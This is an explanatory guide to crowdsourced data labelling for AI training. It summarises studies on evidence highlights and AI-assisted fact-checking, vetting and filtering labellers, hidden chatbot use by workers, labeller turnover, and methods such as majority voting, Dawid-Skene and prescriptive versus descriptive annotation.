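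Next they tried to help people with the difficult sentences. They recruited from the same pool of participants and formed ten separate groups of about 72 people each, spreading those who had taken part in the first experiment evenly across the groups. One group had no help. Eight saw different combinations of the program's search results, quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The tenth group saw a "debate", with one complete output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not.

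To measure over-reliance, the researchers compared people who had help with people who had none on sentences where the program was wrong, because a person who agrees with a wrong verdict might have made the same mistake alone. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups. The figure marked with an asterisk is calculated from the others in its row.

| What participants saw | All 280 | Program right | Program wrong |
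|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45%* |

When people saw both the program's reasoning and its verdict, they did much better where the program was right and much worse where it was wrong. They over-relied on the program despite several warnings that it could be misleading. Offering to double their pay if they reached 80% accuracy did not stop this. People also over-relied on the program when they saw a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning. When they saw only a verdict, they were less accurate on the sentences the program got wrong, but that drop could be due to chance.

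Search results with quotations were the only form of help that raised overall accuracy significantly. They helped when the program was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because it had often found good evidence but reached the wrong verdict. Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference (68.7%). Participants who saw the debate had the lowest score, 64.9%, but they had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have stopped reading.

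The evidence for quotations is weaker than this contrast suggests. The researchers compared nine forms of help with no help, and even if none of them worked, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one would look as good as the quotations did. A fluke is less likely because Parrish and colleagues had earlier found that quotations helped and arguments did not.

All of these forms of help made participants slower, whereas highlights had made workers faster in the earlier experiments. This makes sense, because a highlight marks text that the labeller has to read anyway, while search results and quotations add reading to a task about a single sentence.

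### When labellers no longer need the help

To get enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues ran another round with search results and quotations. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 difficult sentences. Combining these votes with the program's verdicts on the rest gave 91.3% accuracy on the whole set, the best result in the study. The program alone reached 87.7%, and the program combined with unassisted people reached 89.3%.

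Not all of the last two points came from the quotations, however. People who had taken part before could join this round, so many participants were no longer beginners. Individually, they were right on 75.1% of the difficult sentences. In a later round, practised participants with no help reached 74.1% on the same sentences, up from 67.3% for the unassisted group in the earlier test. Practice could therefore explain most of the improvement.

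That later round compared four versions of the task, with an average of 471 participants each. Unassisted people were right on 82.7% of all sentences, compared with 75.1% at the start. Quotations no longer made a significant difference to combined accuracy, which was 90.5% with them and 90.3% without. Showing people everything, including the program's verdict and confidence score, lowered their individual accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The combination of people and program was still more accurate than the program alone, because people were still better than the program on the difficult sentences.

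### Designing and testing the evidence

A requester who uses highlighted evidence has to decide who or what selects it. Labellers who choose their own excerpts leave a record that others can check, but choosing them slows beginners down. If other people mark the text first, merging their highlights removes some of the poor ones. In the experiment by Ramírez and colleagues, F1 scores were about one point higher with merged highlights than with plain text on all three questions, a small but encouraging gain. A program is cheaper for long texts, and the requester can show the passages it finds while hiding its answer.

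Whoever selects the passages should also look for contrary ones. For a privacy policy, that means searching separately for statements that the site shares data and statements that it does not, and showing both. Where the text allows it, they should show a similar number of quotations for each side, because each extra quotation sways labellers towards its side. If a search finds nothing, they should tell labellers so instead of showing the nearest match.

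Labellers can also answer before they see the evidence and then revise. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making an initial decision reduced over-reliance, though they did not test this themselves. It takes longer, and some people will stick to their first answer out of pride. But the requester gets both answers, and can count how often labellers changed a wrong answer to a right one after seeing the evidence, and how often they did the opposite.

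A direct test is to show labellers deliberately wrong highlights on items with known answers. In the hypothetical threat filter, a message might read "I know which school your kids go to. See you at the meeting on Friday." A wrong highlight would mark only the second sentence. Some labellers would see this version, some would see the first sentence marked, and some would see plain text. The requester should mix wrong highlights with correct ones at about the rate expected in the real project, because people who see only useless highlights may learn to ignore them. The requester should also tell labellers that some highlights may be wrong, and leave the answers to these test items out of the training data.

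Let *b* be labellers' accuracy with plain text, *g* their accuracy with correct highlights and *w* their accuracy with wrong ones. If a share *h* of the highlights in the real project will be correct, and the items are otherwise equally hard, highlighting raises individual accuracy only if

*hg* + (1 − *h*)*w* > *b*, which means *h* > (*b* − *w*) / (*g* − *w*).

Suppose the test gives *b* = 70%, *g* = 80% and *w* = 40%. Highlighting then improves individual accuracy if more than 75% of the highlights are correct. If 80% are correct, accuracy rises from 70% to 72%.

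That small gain can turn into a loss once the requester takes a majority vote. If five labellers judge each item independently, the vote is right on 83.7% of items with plain text. With highlights, this falls to 81.7%, because the vote is right on 94.2% of the correctly marked items but only 31.7% of the wrongly marked ones. The wrong highlights push all five labellers towards the same mistake, so the labels contain more systematic error even though each labeller is more accurate. The requester should therefore compare the merged labels as well as the individual ones, and repeat the test after the labellers have had some practice.

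## Choosing, checking and replacing labellers

Clear questions and good evidence don't help if the labeller isn't reading them. Requesters therefore check the labellers as well, usually in this order:

1. An *entry test* asks newcomers a few questions with known answers before they can start.
2. A *trial batch* gives people who pass a small amount of real work, which the requester inspects before offering more.
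3. *Gold items*, for which the requester already knows the correct label, appear unannounced among the other items.
4. *Attention checks* test whether someone is reading at all, for example by telling her to ignore the question and pick the third answer.
5. *Removal* bars people who do badly. The requester may also discard the labels they have already given.

### Entry tests and trial batches

Platforms let requesters restrict a task to people with a good record, but those people may not read the instructions. Rothwell, Carter and colleagues (2015), in *Job Complexity and User Attention in Crowdsourcing Microtasks*, posted a fake geography quiz. In the second paragraph of the instructions, they explained that the quiz was an experiment and gave a secret answer to enter for every question. Only 25% of 509 workers from an open pool entered it, as did 27% of 297 workers who had answered at least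 100 test questions in earlier jobs with at least 70% accuracy. With a prominent warning to read on, 47% of the open pool and 41% of the experienced workers entered it.

People can also fail an entry test because of the task's layout. The same researchers asked workers to mark the people, programmes, channels and genres in sentences about media. When workers had to retype each sentence with tags in it, 45.5% failed the entry quiz, compared with 11.1% when each kind of name had its own box. Only 26 people reached the real items, and they were about equally accurate with either layout (89% and 92%). The quiz probably kept bad labels out of the retyping version, but that version took 60% longer to finish, partly because fewer people were left to do it.

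A short test also lets some people pass by luck. Suppose the pass mark is 80%. Someone who is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance of passing a test of ten questions, and someone who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance. With 30 questions, the chances are 16% and 97%. Thirty questions are a lot to ask of an applicant who may earn nothing, so it makes sense to keep the test short and then judge people on a paid trial batch.

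In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) provide some evidence that a small batch of work is enough to judge a worker. They followed Mechanical Turk workers who wrote 14 pairs of questions and answers about pictures in each task. A worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. Guessing the overall mean for everyone would have given an average error of 6.9 points. The calculation covers only people who completed at least 200 tasks, and those who gave up earlier may have been less predictable.

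### Twelve labellers out of 200

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, combined these steps to find people who could judge summaries of articles. They admitted 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, each with over 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. The workers read definitions and examples of six criteria, such as whether everything in a summary also appears in the article. They restated the instructions in their own words, then answered "yes" or "no" on each criterion for three summaries. The researchers checked the workers' attention by asking them to ignore the last summary and select particular answers.

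Despite their excellent records, 62 of the 200 failed the attention check. Only 26 of the others made few enough mistakes to qualify for a second stage, which involved about an hour of rating 40 summaries on how well they covered the important points. Nineteen of the 26 started it, 12 finished, and the researchers kept all 12. The whole procedure cost $514, or $43 per person kept.

The second stage tested only stamina. One of the 12 labellers submitted most of their work in less time than people usually need to read the articles. Excluding this person raised agreement on the task from an alpha of 0.40 to 0.45.

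Zhang and colleagues then set a new task, comparing the information in pairs of summaries, and opened it to other workers too.

| Labellers | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| 276 workers who met only the basic requirements | 0.08 |
| The most reliable fifth of them, according to a statistical filter | 0.38 |
| Eight workers from CloudResearch, a service with a vetted pool | 0.51 |
| Eight of the 12 selected workers | 0.53 |

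Selection clearly produced agreement among the workers. To test whether they were also correct, the researchers compared their scores on 50 questions with experts' scores. The correlation was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to show whether the selected workers were good or bad. That is about the width one would expect from ten scores rather than 50, so the calculation may have used fewer data points than the description suggests. The experts' scores were an imperfect standard (their alpha was 0.52), but GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, reached a correlation of 0.83 with them.

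The study does not prove that the 12 were inaccurate, but its procedure did not compare the trial batch with expert labels for the same task. A requester who copies the procedure should add that check before hiring anyone.

### What gold items miss

Requesters tend to choose easy gold items, because a labeller who loses her pay over a debatable answer has a fair complaint. Hata and colleagues had workers judge whether short descriptions matched pictures, and included three deliberately obvious checks among the 58 descriptions in each task. One paired "A very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) also picked its four test questions from items on which earlier labellers had agreed very strongly.

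Easy gold items catch people who click at random, but they don't show how people handle difficult items. In the hypothetical threat filter, a crowd that reads every veiled threat as harmless would get a perfect score on gold items made up of open threats and friendly greetings. To detect this, the requester would have to include veiled threats among the gold items and count the mistakes on them separately. This only works for difficulties she already knows about. If she misreads veiled threats herself, her gold labels will be wrong, and she will remove the labellers who read them correctly.

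Raising the pass mark does not seem to make people more careful. Hata and colleagues randomly assigned workers to a pass mark of 70% or 96% on their latest 30 checks, and showed only some of them their current score. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant differences. But of the 267 workers who faced the 96% mark and could see their score, 200 left after falling below it.

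Some of them were probably good labellers. A 96% threshold allows one mistake in 30 checks, and a labeller who gets 95% of checks right on average has a 45% chance of making at least two. Hata and colleagues softened the rule by still accepting any task in which the worker got all three checks right.

### Removing people who disagree

If there are no gold items, a requester can remove the labellers who agree least with everyone else. Suppose the majority marks 90% of messages as harmless. Someone who marks every message as harmless agrees with the majority on 90% of them. A careful labeller who also recognises veiled threats, which make up 15% of the messages, agrees on only 85%, so raw agreement ranks her lower. Kappa ranks her higher, with a score of 0.5 against 0, but it would still rank her below someone who misses the veiled threats and otherwise agrees with the majority.

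Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested such filters on two datasets where researchers had already identified careless or dishonest participants ("spammers") by other means. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, had rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers, had answered questions about their own opinions. The filters included average kappa with other labellers and two methods that estimate each person's reliability from the pattern of labels.

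On the opinion questions, no filter sorted people into spammers and genuine labellers more accurately than keeping everyone. On the harmful-language ratings, two of the three filters were more accurate than keeping everyone, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of people, and they worked best at 2–4%. Once a filter removed more than about 5%, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine labellers.

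Most spammers had answer patterns like anyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, whereas the filters worked best against artificial spammers who answered at random. Someone who always gives the most popular answer can look like an excellent labeller. *NUTMEG* (2025) proposes a way to tell spam from real disagreement, and its simulations suggest that older statistical models can also make good labellers look bad when a minority consistently reads items differently.

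Both of Fleisig and colleagues' datasets concern matters of opinion, so filtering out labellers who often disagree with the others is less risky for factual questions. Even then, it is safer to review the work of a labeller with low agreement than to delete it. Reading 20 of the labeller's unusual answers will often show whether they were careless or had noticed something the others missed.

### Labellers who ask a language model

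Workers can pass attention checks by pasting the questions into a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarise research abstracts.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded what participants typed and pasted. They suspected model use when a participant copied a question and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted it. In the version of the survey that blocked pasting, they judged each response by hand.

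| Platform | Version of the survey | Participants | Suspected of using a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | Five minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific | Ten minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific | Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk | Five minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk | Five minutes, with copying and pasting blocked | 51 | at least 27.5% |

The gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance, but the differences within Prolific amount to only a few people. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seems to have reduced the use of models without improving the data. With copy and paste blocked, 29% of responses were useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

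These are suspicions, since nobody knows who used a model, and the estimates depend heavily on the method. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports possible signs of model use in 45% of participants in one Prolific study. That figure includes anyone who copied or pasted text, which people also do for innocent reasons, so it is better read as an upper limit.

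Researchers often rely on even weaker signs that a worker used a language model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowds. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers from language models, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. But Xu and Malkin's suspected users were if anything slower, taking a median of 607 seconds compared with 372 for the others. Seventeen of the 44 researchers rejected the submissions, and some of them may have rejected honest work.

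All of this evidence concerns written answers. Labellers who only click "yes" or "no" leave no prose to examine and don't need to paste anything back. They also have less reason to consult a model, because clicking at random is quicker. The people Xu and Malkin suspected of using a chatbot got a simple multiple-choice question right only 67% of the time, compared with 91% for everyone else, although all the chatbots the researchers tried answered it correctly. These suspected users may have used a model for the writing and clicked through the rest without much thought.

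The closest evidence on labelling comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which recruited 165 people through CloudResearch to repeat labelling tasks from published studies, with copying blocked and several checks for bots. Language models' labels agreed with those of human coders more than the crowd's did. If most participants had been relying on a good model, their agreement with the coders would probably have been closer to the model's. So the precautions may have worked, but a requester might have got better labels by using the model openly.

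Labellers' hidden use of models matters most when the requester takes a majority vote. Suppose five labellers are each right 80% of the time, independently. Their majority is right on 94% of items. If two of them copy the same model, which is also right 80% of the time, this falls to 90%. If four do, the majority answer is always the model's, and accuracy is 80%. Agreement among the labellers rises as accuracy falls, so a requester who judges quality by agreement will think the labels have improved.

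### Who does the work, and why teams change

Many people who label data for AI companies work through contractors and lose that work when a project ends. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. About a quarter spent more than eight hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available. At the median wage and hours, a worker who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns less than $12 an hour overall.

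In the survey, 87% said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for, and the researchers list unpaid training time and loss of access to work among the workers' difficulties. The organisations behind the survey advocate for these workers, and the people who responded may not be typical, so the percentages are rough guides. Paid entry tests may also pay very little, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, where applicants earned $1 for a test priced at $2 an hour.

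In August 2026 The Conversation published early findings from a researcher's interviews with ten data workers in China and Australia. The workers had no formal contracts, and platforms in China often paid only after someone had checked and accepted the work. Companies would like to keep experienced people, who are faster and need no further instruction, but many leave because the pay is low. All ten said they were getting less work as AI improved, and that the remaining tasks were harder.

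Individual accounts show how abruptly a team can change, but not how often this happens. A communications specialist told the news site bianet in 2026 that her project had tripled its workforce and cut the time allowed per task. Her work fell from twenty hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks, and she left after little more than two months. Another worker had spent two years in a team of 30 when they all learned by email that the project was over.

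### Does a new team mean new labels?

Turnover among labellers might make little difference to the labels if each person's work drifted over time anyway. Hata and colleagues looked for such drift in about nine million answers that Mechanical Turk workers gave over three to nine months. The table covers workers who completed at least 100 tasks.

| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
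|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of pictures | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about pictures | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking those questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Workers hardly changed, except that they got about 25% faster at checking. About 7% of those describing pictures fell into a routine of writing sentences so general that they fitted almost any picture, and these still counted as correct. The researchers measured accuracy against the majority vote of other workers, so a mistake that most workers shared would not show up. The tasks were also simple, and Jain and colleagues' participants seem to have improved with practice on a harder one, fact-checking sentences.

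If each labeller is consistent over time but labellers differ from one another, a shift in a project's labels is more likely to come from replacing people than from tiredness. A few departures can be enough to cause a shift, because the busiest 20% of workers did about 90% of the work, and some did nearly 1% each.

Still, different people may apply the same standard. Hata and colleagues sent each of 15,000 descriptions and answers to three new workers six months after the first vote, and the new majority matched the old one on 99.3% of them. That is reassuring for questions like whether a picture shows a zebra, but it is little evidence that new workers would agree with the old ones about threats or sarcasm.

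OpenAI tested new labellers on a more subjective task in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors, chosen partly through a screening test, wrote and ranked answers to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's chat assistants. The researchers then hired people from the same agencies who had not taken the screening test or supplied any training data. Like the original labellers, they strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3. They agreed with one another on 77% of comparisons, slightly more than the original team (73%), so the screening test did not produce higher agreement.

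The researchers also divided the original labellers into five groups and trained a *reward model*, which predicts the answer a labeller will prefer, on four groups at a time. It predicted the choices of those four groups correctly 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model's advantage over guessing was about an eighth smaller for labellers it had not been trained on. The drop might be larger for a new team from elsewhere, because all five groups had the same instructions and could ask questions in the same chat room.

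Neither study isolates the effect of turnover on a trained model. To do that, researchers would have to train the same model twice on the same items, once with labels from a stable team and once with labels from a team whose members changed halfway through. Someone may have run this experiment, but none of the work described here includes it.

### Giving both groups the same items

A requester can measure the effect on the labels much more easily. Suppose the first group of labellers marks 27% of messages as threats, and the group that replaces it marks 33%. The new group may be stricter, but the messages have also changed, and more of them may really be threats.

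To find out, the requester draws 200 messages at random from the whole project and has both groups label them, with the same number of people per message and the same way of merging their answers.

| | Second group: threat | Second group: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group: threat | 46 | 8 | 54 |
| First group: harmless | 20 | 126 | 146 |
| Total | 66 | 134 | 200 |

Twenty messages (10%) move from "harmless" to "threat" and eight (4%) move the other way, a net shift of 6 percentage points. If both groups applied the same standard and merely made random slips, about as many messages would move in each direction. The standard error, which measures how much the shift would typically vary between samples of 200 messages, is

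√[(0.10 + 0.04 − 0.06²) / 200] = 0.026, or 2.6 points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 11 points. The second group is probably stricter, and the change of labellers could explain the whole rise from 27% to 33%. If the shared messages had shown no shift, the requester would have looked for the cause in the new messages.

Using the same messages makes the comparison much more precise. If each group had labelled a different random sample of 200, the standard error would have been 4.6 points, and a difference of 6 points could easily have been chance. Kappa would have been less useful here because it does not show that the disagreements mostly go one way. It is 0.67 for this table, above the usual threshold of 0.6.

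The standard error accounts for the choice of messages but not the choice of labellers. If one newcomer does half the work, she alone may account for the shift, so the requester should also compare the labellers within each group. It's best to set the shared messages aside at the start of the project, so that the first group can label them before its members leave.

The comparison can't show which group is right, so an expert could read the 28 messages the two groups labelled differently, plus a sample of the rest in case both groups share a mistake. If she mostly agrees with the newcomers, the requester may have to relabel some of the older messages, because a model trained on both sets would learn a mixture of the two standards.

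## Combining answers and deciding what disagreement means

Even a stable group of labellers will give different answers to the same item, and a training program normally needs one label per item. The requester can take a vote, give some labellers more weight, or keep the differing answers and train on them. The right choice depends on why people disagree, which is rarely clear from the votes alone.

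### How much a majority vote adds

If five labellers are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are. The probability of this is

10(0.75)³(0.25)² + 5(0.75)⁴(0.25) + (0.75)⁵ ≈ 0.90.

If labellers are each right 75% of the time and make their errors independently, a majority vote of three would be right 84% of the time, and a vote of nine 95%. Voting tends to help less in practice. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, individuals were right 75.1% of the time, but a majority vote over an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence was right only 80.6% of the time.

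The formula assumes that every item is equally hard. Suppose that labellers are right 90% of the time on seven items out of ten, but only 40% of the time on the other three, because something about those items misleads most people. Average accuracy is still 75%, but a majority of five is right on just 79% of items. It is right on 99% of the easy items but only 32% of the hard ones, compared with 40% for a single labeller. With 25 labellers, accuracy falls to slightly below 75%, so the requester pays for 24 extra people without improving the labels. Shared errors of this kind probably explain much of the shortfall in the fact-checking study too.

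### Estimating each labeller's errors

A majority vote also gives careless labellers the same weight as careful ones. An algorithm that the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979 estimates how reliable each person is, without needing any correct answers. It works like this:

1. Guess the label of every item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and draw up an error table for each labeller. For the threat filter, this shows how often she says "yes" to presumed threats and how often she says "yes" to presumed harmless messages.
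3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability that each message is a threat.
4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, and stop when they hardly change.

Here is one round by hand. Ann, Beth and Cara have judged 60 messages, and the last column shows the result of step 3.

| Ann | Beth | Cara | Messages | Majority vote | Probability of a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
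| yes | yes | yes | 16 | threat | 99.6% |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | threat | 82% |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | threat | 82% |
| no | yes | yes | 2 | threat | 43% |
| yes | no | no | 1 | harmless | 7% |
| no | yes | no | 10 | harmless | 1% |
| no | no | yes | 10 | harmless | 1% |
| no | no | no | 19 | harmless | 0.02% |

By majority vote, 20 messages are threats and 40 are harmless. Ann said "yes" to 18 of the 20 presumed threats (90%) and to 1 of the 40 presumed harmless messages (2.5%). Beth and Cara each said "yes" to 19 of the 20 (95%), but also to 10 of the 40 (25%). They say "yes" too readily, so a "yes" from either of them is weaker evidence of a threat than one from Ann.

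Now take the two messages to which Beth and Cara said "yes" and Ann said "no". A third of all messages are presumed threats, so the two possibilities have these weights:

- threat: 1/3 × 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0301
- harmless: 2/3 × 0.975 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0406

The probability of a threat is 0.0301 / (0.0301 + 0.0406), or 43%, so the algorithm rejects the majority's label. In the second round, each of these messages counts as 0.43 of a threat, the error tables change slightly, and the probability drops to 25%.

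Suppose that 5 of the 19 messages in the last row are veiled threats that all three labellers read as harmless. The algorithm gives each of them about a 1 in 4,400 chance of being a threat. It also treats the five wrong answers as evidence that the labellers are accurate. Further rounds can't correct this, because the algorithm works from the labellers' answers and none of those answers point to the error.

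The multiplication in step 3 also assumes that labellers make mistakes independently. If Beth and Cara had both recognised a kind of threat that Ann misses, the algorithm would have been wrong to overrule them. A requester who has gold items can enter their known labels in step 1 and keep them fixed, which gives the algorithm some information from outside the crowd.

### GPT-4 as an extra labeller

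The same algorithms can merge a model's labels with people's. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) had Mechanical Turk workers sort 3,177 segments of sentences from medical abstracts into five categories: background, purpose, method, finding and other. They collected 20 labels per segment on each of two screen layouts, removed low-performing workers after every batch, and merged the answers in eight ways. They used a biomedical expert's labels as the answer key. The table shows results for the more elaborate layout, excluding labels from removed workers.

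| Way of merging | Crowd alone | Crowd and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 49.0% | 58.3% |
| Dawid-Skene | 63.7% | 78.2% |
| Simplified Dawid-Skene | 81.5% | 87.5% |
| MACE, a method that estimates who is spamming | 80.7% | 87.0% |

GPT-4 alone was right on 83.6% of the segments, better than the best crowd result but worse than the two best combinations. A plain majority vote did badly because most workers were right on only 20–30% of segments, when random clicking would give about 20%. All of them had an excellent record on the platform and had passed a qualification task.

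The simplified version of Dawid-Skene estimates a single accuracy figure for each worker. With five categories, a full error table has 20 separate numbers per worker, and He and colleagues think their dataset was too small to estimate that many reliably. But without GPT-4, the simplified version's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 51.7% when the researchers included the labels of workers they had previously removed. With GPT-4, accuracy was 87.3% even with those labels included, perhaps because one accurate labeller that has judged every item makes it easier to tell which of the others are accurate.

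Adding the crowd's labels helped mainly with findings. The crowd's labels alone, merged by the simplified algorithm, correctly identified 85% of the findings, compared with 78% for GPT-4, but GPT-4 did better on most other categories. Where the crowd had no such advantage, adding its labels mostly lowered accuracy. Only 2 of the 16 combinations of layout and merging method beat GPT-4 alone, and a requester would need expert labels to identify those two. Accuracy generally fell as more workers were added.

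The crowd's price is also hard to justify. The crowd cost $4,508, including the qualification tasks, while GPT-4 cost $122. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so a requester repeating this today would probably find fewer categories in which an ordinary crowd is better than the model. But the answer key came from one person, and a second expert matched it on only 85.9% of segments, so some of the remaining "errors" may be reasonable readings.

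### Mistakes, unclear questions and differences of view

He and colleagues looked at 200 segments on which the crowd's best merged label differed from the expert's. One of them judged that 65 were ambiguous, 27 needed more context and 17 were fragments too short to classify. Weighting workers' answers better would not settle cases like these.

Labellers can disagree for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy. One of them may have made a mistake, such as misreading the message or clicking the wrong button. The instructions or the item may be unclear, so that labellers are answering different questions. Or they may understand the question the same way and hold different views.

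Suppose five labellers judge the message "You're dead on Saturday", sent before a football match, and three of them call it a threat. If one of the three missed the mention of football, she would change her answer on a second look. The requester can usually outvote such mistakes by collecting more labels or giving more weight to reliable labellers. If the labellers are unsure whether sporting boasts count as threats, the requester can add a sentence to the instructions to settle it. But if the question is whether the recipient would have reason to feel frightened, labellers may still disagree after rereading the message repeatedly. The requester then has to decide whose view the filter should follow.

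VariErr, a dataset from 2024, offers a way to separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences, saying whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or neither, and explained each label. All four then judged whether each of the 1,933 labels, including their own, made sense given its explanation. A label is probably a mistake if the person who gave it rejects it on a second look, and more likely to be a legitimate alternative if several people who chose a different label accept it. This takes four extra judgements per label, 7,732 in total, so for a large dataset it would be practical only on a sample.

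### Finding the gaps in the instructions

Requesters often discover unclear instructions only after paying for the labels. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, suggest asking the crowd to look for the gaps first. Their procedure, Find-Resolve-Label, has three stages:

1. Find: workers read the question, search the web for a picture that would be hard to label, and describe the difficulty with a short tag such as "toy dog".
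2. Resolve: the requester picks some of these examples and marks each "yes" or "no".
3. Label: other workers do the actual labelling, with the chosen examples added to the instructions.

The researchers tried it on the question "Is there a dog in this image?" One worker sent a picture of a Chihuahua tagged "toy dog", and the researchers learned that the term covers small breeds as well as children's toys. Another sent a picture of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

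To test the third stage, they gave each of three questions two possible meanings. Nine workers labelled each of 40 pictures. The table shows how often the workers gave the answer the requester wanted.

| Question | What the requester meant | No examples | Random examples | Tags for ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | Real dogs | 75.6% | 83.0% | 91.0% |
| Is there a dog? | Dogs, wolves and foxes | 70.1% | 66.4% | 91.0% |
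| Is there a fake dog? | Animals that resemble dogs | 47.8% | 59.0% | 79.0% |
| Is there a fake dog? | Objects such as statues and toys | 78.7% | 85.5% | 87.0% |
| Is there a toy dog? | Small breeds | 69.1% | 78.7% | 91.0% |
| Is there a toy dog? | Children's toys | 92.9% | 96.0% | 96.9% |

The procedure helped most when workers were unlikely to guess what the requester meant. In the second row, workers given random examples were right on 98.6% of the clear pictures and 41.7% of the ambiguous ones. Pradhan and colleagues report that even the majority vote of nine workers was usually wrong on the ambiguous pictures, so more votes would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

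Tags worked better than sample pictures on all six tasks. A worker who sees a picture of a statue has to guess which feature matters, while the tag "statue" makes it clear that all statues are covered. Workers also applied the examples to related cases. When the instructions ruled out robot dogs but didn't mention stuffed toys, accuracy on stuffed toys still rose from 22% to between 89% and 100%. Wolves and foxes remained difficult because telling them from dogs takes knowledge that an example can't provide.

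Most requesters should expect smaller gains than these. The researchers assembled the 40 pictures partly from ambiguous examples that workers had found, so cases that the tags explain, such as wax dogs and men called Dog, were much more common in the test than in a real collection of pictures. The first stage also needs some supervision. When workers searched without seeing each other's examples, only 9 of 15 submissions fitted the task, compared with 14 of 15 when they could see what others had found. Still, a requester can look through 15 suggestions in a few minutes, which is much faster than relabelling a dataset.

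### One standard or many views

Clearer instructions can tell labellers to set their opinions aside, though they can't remove a real difference of opinion. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that requesters should choose between two approaches before collecting any labels. In *prescriptive* labelling, the requester writes one standard and everyone applies it. In *descriptive* labelling, labellers give their own opinions, and the requester keeps the whole range of answers.

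The researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups and gave them all the same 200 Twitter posts to judge for hate speech.

| Question and instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? With detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? With a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

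(This is Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers.) People who were asked to apply criteria but given only a short definition disagreed as much as people who gave their personal opinions, and there was no systematic difference in which posts they disagreed about. A requester who supplies a sentence or two of definition and assumes that everyone is applying it probably has a dataset of personal opinions.

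The experiment shows that detailed guidelines can make people consistent, not that the guidelines are good.

The best argument for a single standard is that many systems have to follow one anyway. A social media company that removes posts needs to treat similar posts alike, and the people affected should be able to read the rule and object to it, which they can't do if the rule is only the average instinct of a few hundred anonymous labellers. A written standard also makes disagreement useful for quality control, because any disagreement means that either a labeller has misapplied the rule or the rule has a gap. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that labellers record which guideline they applied to each item. The requester could then see which rule causes the most trouble and, if a rule changes, relabel only the items that depended on it.

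Such a standard is hard to write, however. The Facebook moderator guidelines that a whistleblower leaked in 2021 ran to 300 pages, and Röttger and colleagues note that no guidelines cover every case. Whoever sets the standard may also overlook the people it affects most.

The best argument for recording many views is that a majority vote on a matter of opinion can discard a minority's view without anyone noticing. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black labellers were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and LGBTQ+ people were more likely to rate random comments as toxic. If three out of five labellers belong to the group that finds a dialect offensive, a majority vote records their view as the correct answer and deletes the other two labels. If the individual labels are kept, a requester can at least see the split and choose whose judgement to follow. One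 method, jury learning, predicts how a group with a chosen mix of backgrounds would judge an item.

This approach needs far more labellers than most projects can afford. One study that Röttger and colleagues describe had 641 people rate the toxicity of only 15 posts. Five labellers per item can't represent a population. And when there is no correct answer, the requester can't easily tell a sincere minority opinion from a careless click.

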